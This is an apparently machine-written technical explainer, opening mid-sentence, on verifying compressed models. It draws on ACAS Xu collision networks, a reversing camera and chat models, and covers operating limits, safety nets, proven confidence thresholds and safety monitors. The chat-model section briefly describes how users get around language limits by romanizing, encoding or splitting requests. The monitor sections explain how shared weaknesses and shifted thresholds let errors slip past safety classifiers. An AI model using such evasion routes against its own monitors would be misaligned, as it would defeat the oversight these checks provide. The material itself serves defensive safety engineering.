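Moonshot has named quantization as a possible cause of differences between hosts, but its announcements don't measure how much of the difference quantization causes. Customers can't measure this from outside either, because the host controls both the weights and the software. They can treat each host as a separate build and test it with the tool calls and refusal prompts from their own product. They can also repeat those tests regularly, since a host can change its software or weights without changing the model's name.

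## Limiting where the compressed model may operate

If a compressed model fails its tests only in certain conditions, the team can keep the model and rule out its use in those conditions, which gives it a narrower operating domain than the original. This restriction works only if the failures cluster in conditions that the device can measure without relying on the model. For example, the team could restrict the reversing camera to good light, because a light meter can detect darkness. The team couldn't rule out its use near children in dark coats, because the camera would first have to detect the child.

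### Drawing a boundary

Setting a limit takes four steps.

1. Find the conditions in which the compressed model fails.
2. Draw a boundary around the conditions in which it has passed, with a margin for measurement errors and for the time a handover takes.
3. Test the model inside the boundary again, on new data.
4. Make sure that the system detects when it is about to cross the boundary, and that it can do something safe at that point.

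Suppose the compressed camera model may miss at most 1 per cent of people. The team sorts 10,000 images of people by light level and gets these results:

| Light level (lux) | Images | Missed | Miss rate (%) | 95% upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 4,000 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| 20 to 50 | 3,000 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 10 to 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Under 10 | 1,000 | 111 | 11.1 | 13 |

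The model clearly fails below 10 lux. Between 10 and 20 lux its miss rate is just under the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 1.4 per cent. The team has therefore verified the model only above 20 lux, and should measure its margin from there:

limit = edge of the verified range + sensor error + (fastest change × handover time)

The limit is 20 + 2 + 6 × 1 = 28 lux if the light meter can be wrong by 2 lux, the light can fall by 6 lux a second as the car backs into a garage, and the driver needs one second to take over.

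Many streets are darker than 28 lux at night, even with street lights, so drivers would lose automatic braking when they find it hardest to see. A less compressed model might be a better choice than such a limit.

### ACAS Xu and the networks that replace its table

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-studied example of how much can be lost by limiting where a model may operate. It advises an aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its seven inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its five possible advisories are a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) to the left or right, a strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

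The designers calculated scores for millions of situations in advance, using an optimization that weighs the risk of collision against needless alerts. They stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the advisory with the best score. The table is the original, and the compressed version is a set of neural networks trained to imitate it, much as in distillation.

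Published figures for the table's size differ because they describe different versions. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) gives hundreds of gigabytes for the full result of the optimization, and over 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out where the scores vary smoothly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables of 944 megabytes each (4.7 gigabytes in total), one for each previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system needs at least 4 GiB of memory (about 4.3 gigabytes), while GE Aerospace's latest flight management computers have 512 megabytes.

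The networks are about a thousand times smaller than the table. Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights, which took up 2.4 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes splitting the table into parts and training a small network on each, which made the calculation as fast as looking up the table. The widely studied version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives their total size as about 3 megabytes. Boniol and colleagues estimate 53 kilobytes for each network, or 2.4 megabytes for all 45.

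The single network picked a different advisory from the table in only 2.07 per cent of situations, partly because Julian and colleagues had more heavily penalized errors that could change the best advisory. But when Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables, the networks matched only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries that advise a turn, and 92 to 99 per cent of those that advise no turn. These tables have more entries than the one Julian and colleagues used, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the table rather than from compression.

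### Searching backwards from collisions

A wrong advisory doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system issues a new one every second and can correct itself. Most proofs about the networks cover only single outputs, such as whether the system advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) followed the aircraft over time, but only in selected scenarios.

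Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions over their whole operating range. The aircraft's own speed could range from 100 to 1,200 feet per second (110 to 1,320 km/h), and the intruder's could be up to 1,200 feet per second. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft were at the same altitude and within 500 feet horizontally, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

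Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards.

1. It divides all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It rounds each earlier situation to a point on a grid and runs the network there. If the network's advisory is not the one that led to the collision, the method discards that situation.
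4. It repeats this for the remaining situations, going back another second each time.
5. If no situations remain, the collisions in that group cannot happen. If a chain reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, the method has found a complete path to a collision.

Bak and Tran call the rounding in step 3 quantization, but it applies to the network's inputs and leaves its weights unchanged. Rounding makes the number of possible inputs finite, so the method can check each one by running the network. Unlike most of the proof methods described earlier, it works for networks of any size, but only if they have few input variables. It would not work for camera images, because even a 784-pixel image with only two brightness levels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

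When the search found a path to a collision, Bak and Tran replayed it with unrounded inputs. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this process eventually shows either that the rounded system is safe or that the unrounded one has a real collision.

The first attempt involved 1,267,200 groups of collisions. The search usually found a counterexample within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The collisions also happened with unrounded inputs. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail, including two from later searches over narrower speed ranges.

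| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the network steered it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept advising right turns, and the aircraft ended up 498.5 feet apart as they lost vertical separation |
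| 111 | 390 | The network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

The collision at 114 feet per second is the most worrying because it would not have happened without the system.

### The range that Bak and Tran could prove safe

In many of the collisions, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's speed. They proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

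When they extended the range down to 950 feet per second, the proof failed, and a finer search found the collision at 964.1. There, the aircraft started at different heights and lost vertical separation after 75 seconds. In level flight, the rounded system was still safe between 950 and 1,000. A team that knew only about the failure at 964.1 might have set the limit just above it, but the proof covers only speeds from 1,000 up.

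Limiting the model to the proven part of its operating range leaves only 200 of the original 1,100 feet per second and excludes all slow aircraft. NASA's Ikhana, the propeller aircraft on which ACAS Xu was flight tested in 2014, can't fly anywhere near 1,000 feet per second. Aviation standards reduce the usable range further. Christensen and colleagues say these standards cap ground speed at 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, which leaves only the 13 feet per second above 1,000. An ordinary margin for errors in measuring speed could use that up.

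The same cap also rules out three of the four collisions in the table, because the intruder was flying faster than 600 knots. In the fourth, the intruder was flying at 390 feet per second. If the intruder's speed is capped too, more of the aircraft's own speed range might be safe. For example, a team could require the aircraft to fly at least a third as fast as the intruder, with both below 600 knots. This rule would exclude all four collisions, but the team would still have to search the remaining range for others.

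Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system was safe for a single pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The proof took about a minute. This result would be hard to turn into an operating limit, because an operator can control the speed of its own aircraft but not the intruder's. An intruder that flew too fast would put the system outside the conditions covered by the proof at the moment it was needed.

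The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second also assumes that the sensors make no errors, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. It checks for collisions only once a second, although two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the starting groups could extend the analysis to the moments between checks.

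These assumptions weaken the proof but not the counterexamples, since a system that fails in ideal conditions can't be safe in general. To rely on the proof, a team would have to build the same rounding into its product and keep the aircraft's speed within the limit for the whole encounter. The proof doesn't cover an aircraft that speeds up to 1,000 feet per second when an intruder is already close.

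### What random simulations missed

Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number that developers had used to test the original networks. They drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. Over 100 batches of level flight, they found an average of 17.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 simulations. With the aircraft starting at different heights, the average was only 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would contain no collisions.

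In 300 million simulations, every collision happened at an own speed of 452.3 feet per second or less. The backward search found one in level flight at 881.6, as well as the one at 964.1. A team that relied on the simulations might have allowed the compressed model to operate at any speed above 500 feet per second, because about 190 million of the simulations were above that speed and none had a collision.

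By the rule of three, this result implies that collisions above 500 feet per second occur in at most about one in 60 million encounters of this kind. But speeds and directions are not evenly distributed in real traffic, so some dangerous combinations may be more common there.

### Whether compression caused the collisions

The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes the failures to the compressed version, but they didn't test the original table in the same encounters. The table might have failed in some of them too.

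Good evidence shows that the table is not always safe. Julian and colleagues simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and found a collision probability of 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with their single network. In one encounter, the network advised a turn slightly earlier than the table did and avoided a collision that occurred with the table. Julian and colleagues think the network did better because it smooths out the jumps between neighbouring table entries. Compression can therefore lower the average risk and still add new failures.

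Boniol and colleagues checked the tables directly using binary decision diagrams, which reach each answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The diagrams store identical parts only once, so they can reproduce a table's advisories exactly in much less space. The researchers tested ten rules that others had written for the networks. Four of the rules failed in at least one of the five tables, including some already proved for a few of the networks. This shows that an advisory can be wrong even when it comes from the original table, although these violations are not collisions.

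In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues found potentially unsafe advisories in the table of a related system, ACAS Xa, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They compared all 648.6 billion points they defined in the table with a mathematical description of safe advisories. At 2.3 to 2.4 per cent of the points, the table's advisory could lead to a collision and a different advisory would have been safer.

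In one example, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the height of a descending intruder. The table's advice was not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off, and the intruder came down on it about 20 seconds later. The cause was poor timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

The percentage overstates the danger, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows the same advisory for the rest of the encounter, whereas the real system would have corrected that advisory in many cases. ACAS Xa also has a different table from ACAS Xu, so this result doesn't show what the ACAS Xu table would have done in Bak and Tran's encounters.

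The four collisions probably don't all have the same cause. In the one at 140 feet per second, the intruder was so fast that even a turn at the edge of the system's range came too late. The table might also fail in that encounter if its range ends at the same distance.

The collision at 111 feet per second looks more like a new failure mode. The network changed its advisory when the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind" but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump also causes errors in networks for a simplified version of the system, and suggest using the angle's sine and cosine as inputs instead. This would be better than a limit, since no operator can stop other aircraft from approaching from behind.

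A team could check whether compression caused each collision by replaying it with the table. If the table avoids the collision, compression introduced the failure, and storing the correct entry alongside the network could prevent it. If the table fails too, the limit should apply to both the table and the network.

A team can also avoid new errors by compressing the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues' five diagrams take about 12 megabytes in total, which would fit easily in a flight computer with 512 megabytes. They store only the best advisory, not the scores, so they can't handle encounters with several intruders. Where that restriction is acceptable, it is a much smaller loss than giving up most of the speed range.

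### Limits for a chat model

A team can also restrict a compressed chat model to the conditions in which it passed its tests. If quantization has weakened the model's answers or refusals in Korean, the team might offer the product only in English. It could also limit the length of conversations or the tools the model may use. Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits better than others.

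| Limit | How the software enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Counts the word fragments before each reply | The software drops text that the model needed |
| Tools | Blocks any call that is not on a list | The model misuses a permitted tool |
| Language | Runs a language detector on each message and reply | Short, mixed or disguised text |
| Topic | Runs a classifier on each message and reply | Harmless-looking requests with a harmful purpose |

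Length is most like an aircraft's speed, because the software can measure it exactly and leave a margin. Suppose the model passed its tests with up to 16,000 word fragments. If the developer's instructions take 1,500, a search result can add 4,000 and a reply can add 1,000, the rest of the conversation must stay below 9,500. When the conversation reaches that limit, the software should end it or start a new conversation with the safety instructions in place.

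Limits on tools are also easy to enforce, because separate software carries out the model's tool calls. If the model requests a bank transfer and the list of permitted tools allows only searches, the software blocks the transfer. But a permitted tool can return text that falls outside the model's other limits. An English-speaking user might ask for a search that returns a long page in Korean, so the software has to check what the tools return as well as what the user types.

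A language limit depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, 95,000 in English and 5,000 in languages the team has not tested. If the detector misses 3 per cent of the messages in untested languages, 150 get through every day. If it also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the English messages, users get 950 needless errors a day. A user can also ask in English for an answer in Korean, so the software has to check the reply too.

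It isn't obvious how to add a margin to a language limit. An aircraft flying at 1,010 feet per second is 10 feet per second over a limit of 1,000, but no similar scale measures how far a message that mixes English and Korean is from the messages the team tested. The team also can't check everything inside the limit. Bak and Tran could cover their speed range with 3.7 million cases, but the number of possible English conversations is practically unlimited, and many harmful requests are in plain English.

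Some users will also try to get around the limit, for example by spelling Korean words in Latin letters, encoding a request or splitting it across several messages. A team that measures a detector's error rate only on ordinary messages will therefore underestimate how often these users succeed.

The simplest limit is an instruction to the model, such as "answer only in English and do not discuss medicines". This is a useful first step, but compression can also weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. The software around the model should therefore enforce any limit that the safety case depends on.

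## Adding a safety monitor and a fallback

An operating limit keeps a compressed model out of conditions where its team expects it to fail, but the model will still make some errors within that limit. A safety monitor checks for those errors while the product is running and switches to a fallback when it detects a likely error.

### What each kind of monitor can catch

The table shows four kinds of monitor that the reversing camera could use.

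| What the monitor checks | Example in the camera | Compression errors it can catch | Compression errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Whether the image is too dark, blurred or unusual | Errors in bad conditions, such as low light | Errors on ordinary images, such as a child in a dark coat in good light |
| The output | Whether a person three metres away vanishes within a thirtieth of a second | Flickering answers, sudden jumps and impossible values | A steady, plausible wrong answer |
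| The model's confidence | Whether the top score is above a threshold | Close calls that rounding has reversed | Confident errors |
| Agreement with a second system | Whether the parking sensors report an object when the model answers "clear" | Errors of any kind, including confident ones | Errors that both systems make |

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes an input monitor for a Renault factory, where a model inspects photographs of welds. Kaakai and Raffi changed the brightness and blur of test photographs to find the range in which the model worked well, then wrote simple rules that raise an alarm when a photograph falls outside that range. LNE, a French testing institute, independently evaluated the rules on 11,000 images.

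| Problem with the image | Affected images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |

The rules found nearly all the bad images, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. LNE checked whether the monitor recognized bad images, not whether the model misjudged the welds, so the results don't show how many of the model's errors the monitor would catch.

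ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by an AI research institute in Toulouse, distinguishes monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data from monitors that detect inputs on which a particular model is likely to fail. Compression changes which images the model gets wrong but not which images are unusual, so a monitor of the first kind would let through new errors on familiar images. ANITI adds that even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would reject some correct answers. Compression can also narrow the range of brightness that the model tolerates, so the team should repeat the tests that set the monitor's limits.

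Kaakai and Raffi propose checking whether an output is out of range now, whether it has oscillated recently, and whether its trend will soon take it out of range. These checks are mainly meant to catch runs of wrong answers. The check for recent oscillation might have flagged the ACAS Xu network that switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before a collision. Kaakai and Raffi were still developing the checks on past and future values, so there are no results for those.

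A confidence monitor works because most disagreements between the compressed model and the original are close calls, but it will still miss some. Based on Hu and colleagues' ResNet20 test, a threshold of 80 per cent would miss roughly a fifth of the changed answers if the compressed model is about as confident as the original.

The second system could be the original model. Comparing the two would catch every disagreement but miss errors that both make, and running both takes more computing power than running the original alone. A different sensor is usually a better check.

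### How many errors get past a monitor

Suppose the compressed camera model makes an error in one of every 1,000 manoeuvres. The monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other manoeuvres. In 100,000 manoeuvres:

- the model makes 100 errors
- the monitor catches 95 of them and misses 5
- the monitor raises 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms
- the fallback takes over 95 + 1,998 = 2,093 times, or in about 2.1 per cent of manoeuvres

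The general formulas are:

errors left = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

fallback rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Only about one alarm in 22 is for a real error. A driver who reverses four times a day would get an alarm about every twelve days, which may be acceptable. But if the 2 per cent false-alarm rate applied to every image, at thirty images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 1.7 seconds. It therefore has to combine evidence from several images before it raises an alarm.

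The fallback can fail too. If it fails in 1 per cent of the manoeuvres it takes over, it adds about 21 failures to the 5 that the monitor missed. If it fails in 4.5 per cent, the total is 100, the same as with no monitor. Each false alarm makes the fallback take over a manoeuvre that the model would have handled correctly, so an unreliable fallback can cancel out the monitor's benefit.

Showing that a monitor catches 95 per cent of errors also takes a lot of testing, because only the manoeuvres in which the model fails count. By the calculation used earlier for rare failures, the monitor would have to catch 59 independent errors without a miss. If the model makes one error per 1,000 manoeuvres, the team would need about 59,000 manoeuvres to collect them.

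### Weaknesses that the model and the monitor share

The monitor will miss more errors if it has trouble with the same inputs as the model. If this reduces its detection rate to 60 per cent, for example, it misses 40 of the 100 errors, eight times as many as before. But the fallback rate falls only slightly, from 2.09 to 2.06 per cent, so a team that tracked that rate alone would probably not notice the problem.

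One of the design principles that Kaakai and Raffi list is that a model and its monitor should have no dangerous failure in common. There are several ways in which a compressed model and its monitor can break this rule:

- Both learned from the same images, which included few children in dark coats.
- The monitor reads the compressed model's internal activations. If low-rank approximation has removed the signal for a crouching child, as in the earlier example, a monitor that reads later layers has lost it too.
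- The same tool compressed both, with the same fault.
- Both run on the same chip, so overheating or a full memory affects them together.

Parking sensors avoid most of these problems because they use ultrasound, need no training images and can run on a separate chip. But soft clothing reflects ultrasound poorly, so a child in a thick, dark coat could be hard for both the camera and the sensors to detect.

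To find out how many errors will reach the user, the team should run the monitor on the errors that the compressed model actually made:

failures of the whole system = model's error rate × share of those errors that the monitor misses

A common mistake is to use the monitor's miss rate on a general test set instead. In the example, this would predict 5 errors in 100,000 manoeuvres when the real number was 40. The team should also calculate the share separately for each group of people and each condition, since the shared weakness may affect only one group or condition.

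### The hybrid ACAS Xu controller

Most monitors can only estimate when a model is wrong, but if the model has only a few inputs, engineers can find many of its errors in advance. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues did this for the networks that replace the ACAS Xu table, using a five-step method (*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, 2021).

1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes. The edges of each box are neighbouring values in the table, such as two neighbouring distances.
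2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of the box.
3. Work out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside the box. If all of them are on the list, the box passes.
4. Store the table's entries for every box that fails.
5. In flight, look up which box the aircraft is in. Use the table entry if there is one, and the network otherwise.

The stored entries, called a safety net, cover every failed box, so the system does not need to detect errors as they happen.

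A box can pass even if the network and the table don't always agree inside it. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory for the box to pass. In the rest, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may give any of them.

To limit the work, Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414 (481 and 454 km/h), and assumed both were already at the same height. That left three inputs (distance, direction and heading) and 304,000 boxes.

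They checked the boxes in two passes. DeepPoly, a fast analysis tool, calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but may be too wide, so it can prove that a box passes but not that one fails. The DeepPoly pass took 14 to 16 minutes for each type of network. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then examined the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours. Most of the difficult boxes were in situations where the system advises a turn.

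Damour and colleagues tested the widely studied ACAS Xu networks and two types of their own. They trained their own networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, or learning the training data too closely, which is normally a fault but was acceptable here because the networks only had to reproduce the table. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, so the storage figures also show roughly how many boxes failed.

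| Networks | Storage for failed boxes | Failed boxes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely studied networks | 974 kB | 40,600 (13%) |
| Six layers of 50 neurons, retrained | 4.1 kB | 170 (0.06%) |
| Four layers, narrowing from 128 to 16 neurons | 4.0 kB | 170 (0.06%) |

The 24 bytes record only the position of the box. A one-byte advisory for each would add about 4 per cent.

Other sources give less favourable figures. Christensen and colleagues cite 162 and 39 kB for the same study's safety nets, about forty and ten times the figures in the last two rows. Even 162 kB is tiny compared with the table's 4.7 gigabytes. ANITI later presented results for several networks, with both fixed and varying speeds. The labels in the table are ANITI's own and seem to refer to how each network was trained.

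| Network | Time with fixed speeds | Boxes proved | Time with varying speeds | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely studied | 5 days | 84% | Over a year | – |
| "Adversarial" | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| "Corner" | 32 hours | 90% | Over a month | – |
| "Deellip" | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The choice of network affected the running time far more than it affected the share of boxes proved. A team that plans to verify a network should therefore consider how long verification will take when training it.

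Varying the speeds makes the safety net much larger. The ACAS Xu table has 12 values for each aircraft's speed, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of speed ranges and about 36.8 million boxes. In the two cases that ANITI completed, between 2.4 and 2.6 million boxes remained unproved. A box with five inputs takes 40 bytes, so storing the unproved boxes would take about 100 megabytes. This would fit in a flight computer with 512 megabytes, but it is far more than the 2.4 megabytes that the 45 widely studied networks take up.

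Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that these are usually the worst case and that the advisories are similar for slower aircraft. The collisions Bak and Tran found are a reason to check this claim. In three of the four described earlier, the aircraft with the network was flying at 140 feet per second or less. None of the four happened at the speeds Damour and colleagues checked, so their safety net doesn't cover these collisions.

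With a safety net for all speeds, the hybrid system would follow the table's advisories wherever the network departed from them. If the table itself gave a dangerous advisory, the system would give it too, because Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement.

Boniol and colleagues also object that storing parts of the table uses up some of the memory that compression saved and makes the system more complicated. Their own exact diagrams, described earlier, don't need a network or a safety net.

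### A safety net for openCAS

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, built a simpler safety net for openCAS, an open-source version of the ACAS X family. The safety net stores only the individual points at which the networks are known to fail. In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues applied this method to two simplified systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

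They ran each network at every point in the table and, wherever the network was wrong, stored the correct advisory in the safety net. This needs no solver. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest point in the table. It uses the stored advisory if the safety net has one for that point, and runs the network otherwise.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
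| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks (MiB) | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Size of the safety net (MiB) | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Total (MiB) | 4.76 | 222.83 |

On an ordinary workstation processor, producing an advisory took an average of 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. The system has one second for each advisory, so even a much slower flight computer should be fast enough.

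The combined system matches the table at every point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the safety net larger. Between points, the combined system and the original can give different advisories, because the original blends the scores of neighbouring points while the combined system uses the nearest point. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between points.

The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu system needs, but HCAS and VCAS are far simpler. HCAS allows only one speed, 200 feet per second, for both aircraft. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advisories in a fixed order, using one byte for each point. This list would give the same advisories and take 2.15 megabytes for HCAS and 36.5 megabytes for VCAS, less than the safety nets and networks in the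 table.

Most of the VCAS total comes from the safety net's storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. A plain list with half a byte for each point, enough for the nine possible advisories, would still be slightly smaller at 18 megabytes. A safety net might save memory in the full ACAS Xu system, which has about 1.2 billion points in each part. Christensen and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect a full-scale version to be considerably larger.

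### CoMPAQt and proven confidence thresholds

Storing every error is impossible for a model with many inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, present a tool called CoMPAQt that uses the quantized model's decision margin instead. Before the model goes into use, the tool calculates a limit for each class:

limit for a class = largest margin with which the quantized network chooses that class when the original chooses another

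The calculation covers every possible input, so CoMPAQt can use the limit as a proven threshold for monitoring confidence. If the quantized network later chooses the class with a margin above the limit, the original would certainly have chosen it too. If the margin is at or below the limit, the two may disagree, and the system checks further.

To find the limits, the tool describes both networks as one optimization problem with linear formulas and yes-or-no variables. An exact description would need ten of these variables for each 8-bit neuron, which would take too long to solve. The tool instead allows each rounding error to be anywhere within half a step, which needs only one or two variables per neuron. This can make the limit higher than necessary and cause false alarms, but it can't make the limit too low.

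When a margin is too small, the tool can run a more precise version of the same network. Suppose the limits for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network outputs that class with a margin of 2. The tool skips the 12-bit network, because a margin of about 2 would also be below the 12-bit limit, and runs the 16-bit network. If the 16-bit margin is above its limit, the tool returns the 16-bit network's answer. Otherwise it runs the original network.

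This method guarantees the original's answer for every input. On average, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that it reduced the cost of computation by a factor of 3.8 compared with always running the original. Ordinary quantization was cheaper still, by a factor of 1.4, but came with no guarantee. They measure cost by the square of the number of bits in each multiplication, counting 24 bits for a 32-bit floating-point number:

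| Version | Cost |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8² = 64 |
| 16-bit | 16² = 256 |
| Original | 24² = 576 |

If every input goes through the 8-bit network, 20 per cent also need the 16-bit one, and 5 per cent need the original as well, the average computation per input is 64 + 0.2 × 256 + 0.05 × 576 = 144, a quarter of what the original uses. But an input that needs all three networks uses 896, about 56 per cent more than running the original alone. A system with a deadline has to allow extra time for these inputs.

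The method also saves computing power and battery life but not memory. A device that stores 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit versions needs 56 bits for each weight, compared with 32 for the original. The method wouldn't help a team that compressed its model to make it fit in memory.

For such devices, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a second method that uses only low-precision networks. They train several networks for the same task and quantize each one. The system runs them in turn until one has a margin above its limit. If none does, it returns the first network's answer with a warning. This method reduced computation by a factor of 4.1 and agreed with the original on 99.994 per cent of the test inputs. The guarantee is weaker because, if the second network passes the check, its answer matches that network's own unquantized version, which may disagree with the model that the team originally tested.

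The results cover small networks, with two hidden layers or two convolutional layers, on tasks such as predicting income and reading handwritten digits. They also include ACAS Xu, where an ordinary 8-bit network led to flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the original network. The calculation's difficulty grows exponentially with the number of neurons times the number of bits, so it is unlikely to work for a camera model soon. The guarantee covers only agreement with the original network, which may itself be wrong.

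### Resetting confidence thresholds

Teams that can't calculate a proven limit have to choose a threshold by testing, and choose it again after compression because the model's confidence may have changed.

Suppose the original camera model makes 100 errors in a test, and a monitor that rejects answers with confidence below 0.80 catches 95 of them. The compressed model also makes 100 errors but is more confident, so the same monitor catches only 60. Accuracy has not changed, but the monitor now misses 40 errors instead of 5. Raising the threshold to 0.90 might catch 95 errors again, but it would also reject more correct answers.

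ANITI points out that many studies rate monitors by measures that don't depend on the threshold. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. If compression raises the confidence of every answer but keeps their order, AUROC stays the same, but the monitor misses more errors at the old threshold. The team should therefore judge the monitor at the threshold the product will use, in four steps.

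1. Run the compressed model on labelled images that the team has not used for training or for choosing the build.
2. For each possible threshold, count the errors caught and the correct answers rejected.
3. Choose a threshold that leaves few enough errors and doesn't start the fallback too often.
4. Measure both rates again on new images, for each group and condition.

If no threshold meets both requirements, the model's confidence no longer separates its errors from its correct answers well enough. The team then needs another kind of monitor or a less compressed model.

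### When the monitor is compressed too

A monitor that runs on the same small device as the model often has to be small too. Chat products commonly use a safety classifier, a second language model that reads each request and reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is a compressed safety classifier for phones. Meta reported in 2024 that it takes up about 440 megabytes, roughly a seventh the size of the version it was made from, and classifies messages about as well.

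On a phone with a 3.5-gigabyte chat model, this classifier would add about 13 per cent to the memory needed, while the larger version would nearly double it. The compressed classifier still needs the same paired test as any other compressed model, with separate counts for each language and each type of harm.

Small losses in accuracy matter more in a monitor than in most models. If a classifier's detection rate drops from 95 to 90 per cent, twice as many harmful replies get through. False alarms need a separate test, because heavy pruning nearly doubled the false-alarm rate of the intrusion detector in Biswas's study without making it miss more attacks.

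A classifier may also share weaknesses with the chat model it checks. In Ferrara's main stereotype test, a judge model from the chat model's own family flagged far fewer answers than an independent judge. The independent judge may have been too strict, so this doesn't prove that the related judge missed answers it should have flagged. But the gap is large enough that a team using a classifier from the same family should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

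The best test of the compressed classifier uses harmful replies that the compressed chat model actually gave, including replies to disguised requests. The team counts how many of these the classifier catches, then runs it on ordinary conversations to count false alarms. A classifier may do well on a public collection of plainly harmful messages but badly on these replies, because the chat model has already refused most of the plain requests, and the requests that get through are harder to recognize.

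The fallback for a blocked reply can be a standard refusal, which is usually safe but frustrating when the request was harmless. If the phone is online, the app can instead send the request to the original model on a server. The user then waits longer, and the request leaves the phone, which may be a problem if the product promises to keep conversations on the device.

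## How much development time these steps add

Each new build repeats much of the work, so the time a team needs depends largely on how many builds it makes before one passes. There seem to be no public figures for how many working days compression adds to a project, so a team has to make its own estimate. The best figures to check that estimate against come from conventional software.

### One-time work and work for every build

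*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety argument for perception models in automated driving. Its claims and test sets depend on the task rather than the particular model. When the model changes, developers have to measure or check its error limits again, and software can then update the claims that depend on those limits. The work on the reversing camera similarly divides into parts that depend on the task and parts that depend on the model.

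| Part of the work | Once | For every build |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Analyse hazards and set limits for each group of people | Check whether the build creates a new requirement |
| Test data | Collect and label images, write the test software | Run both models and inspect the changed answers |
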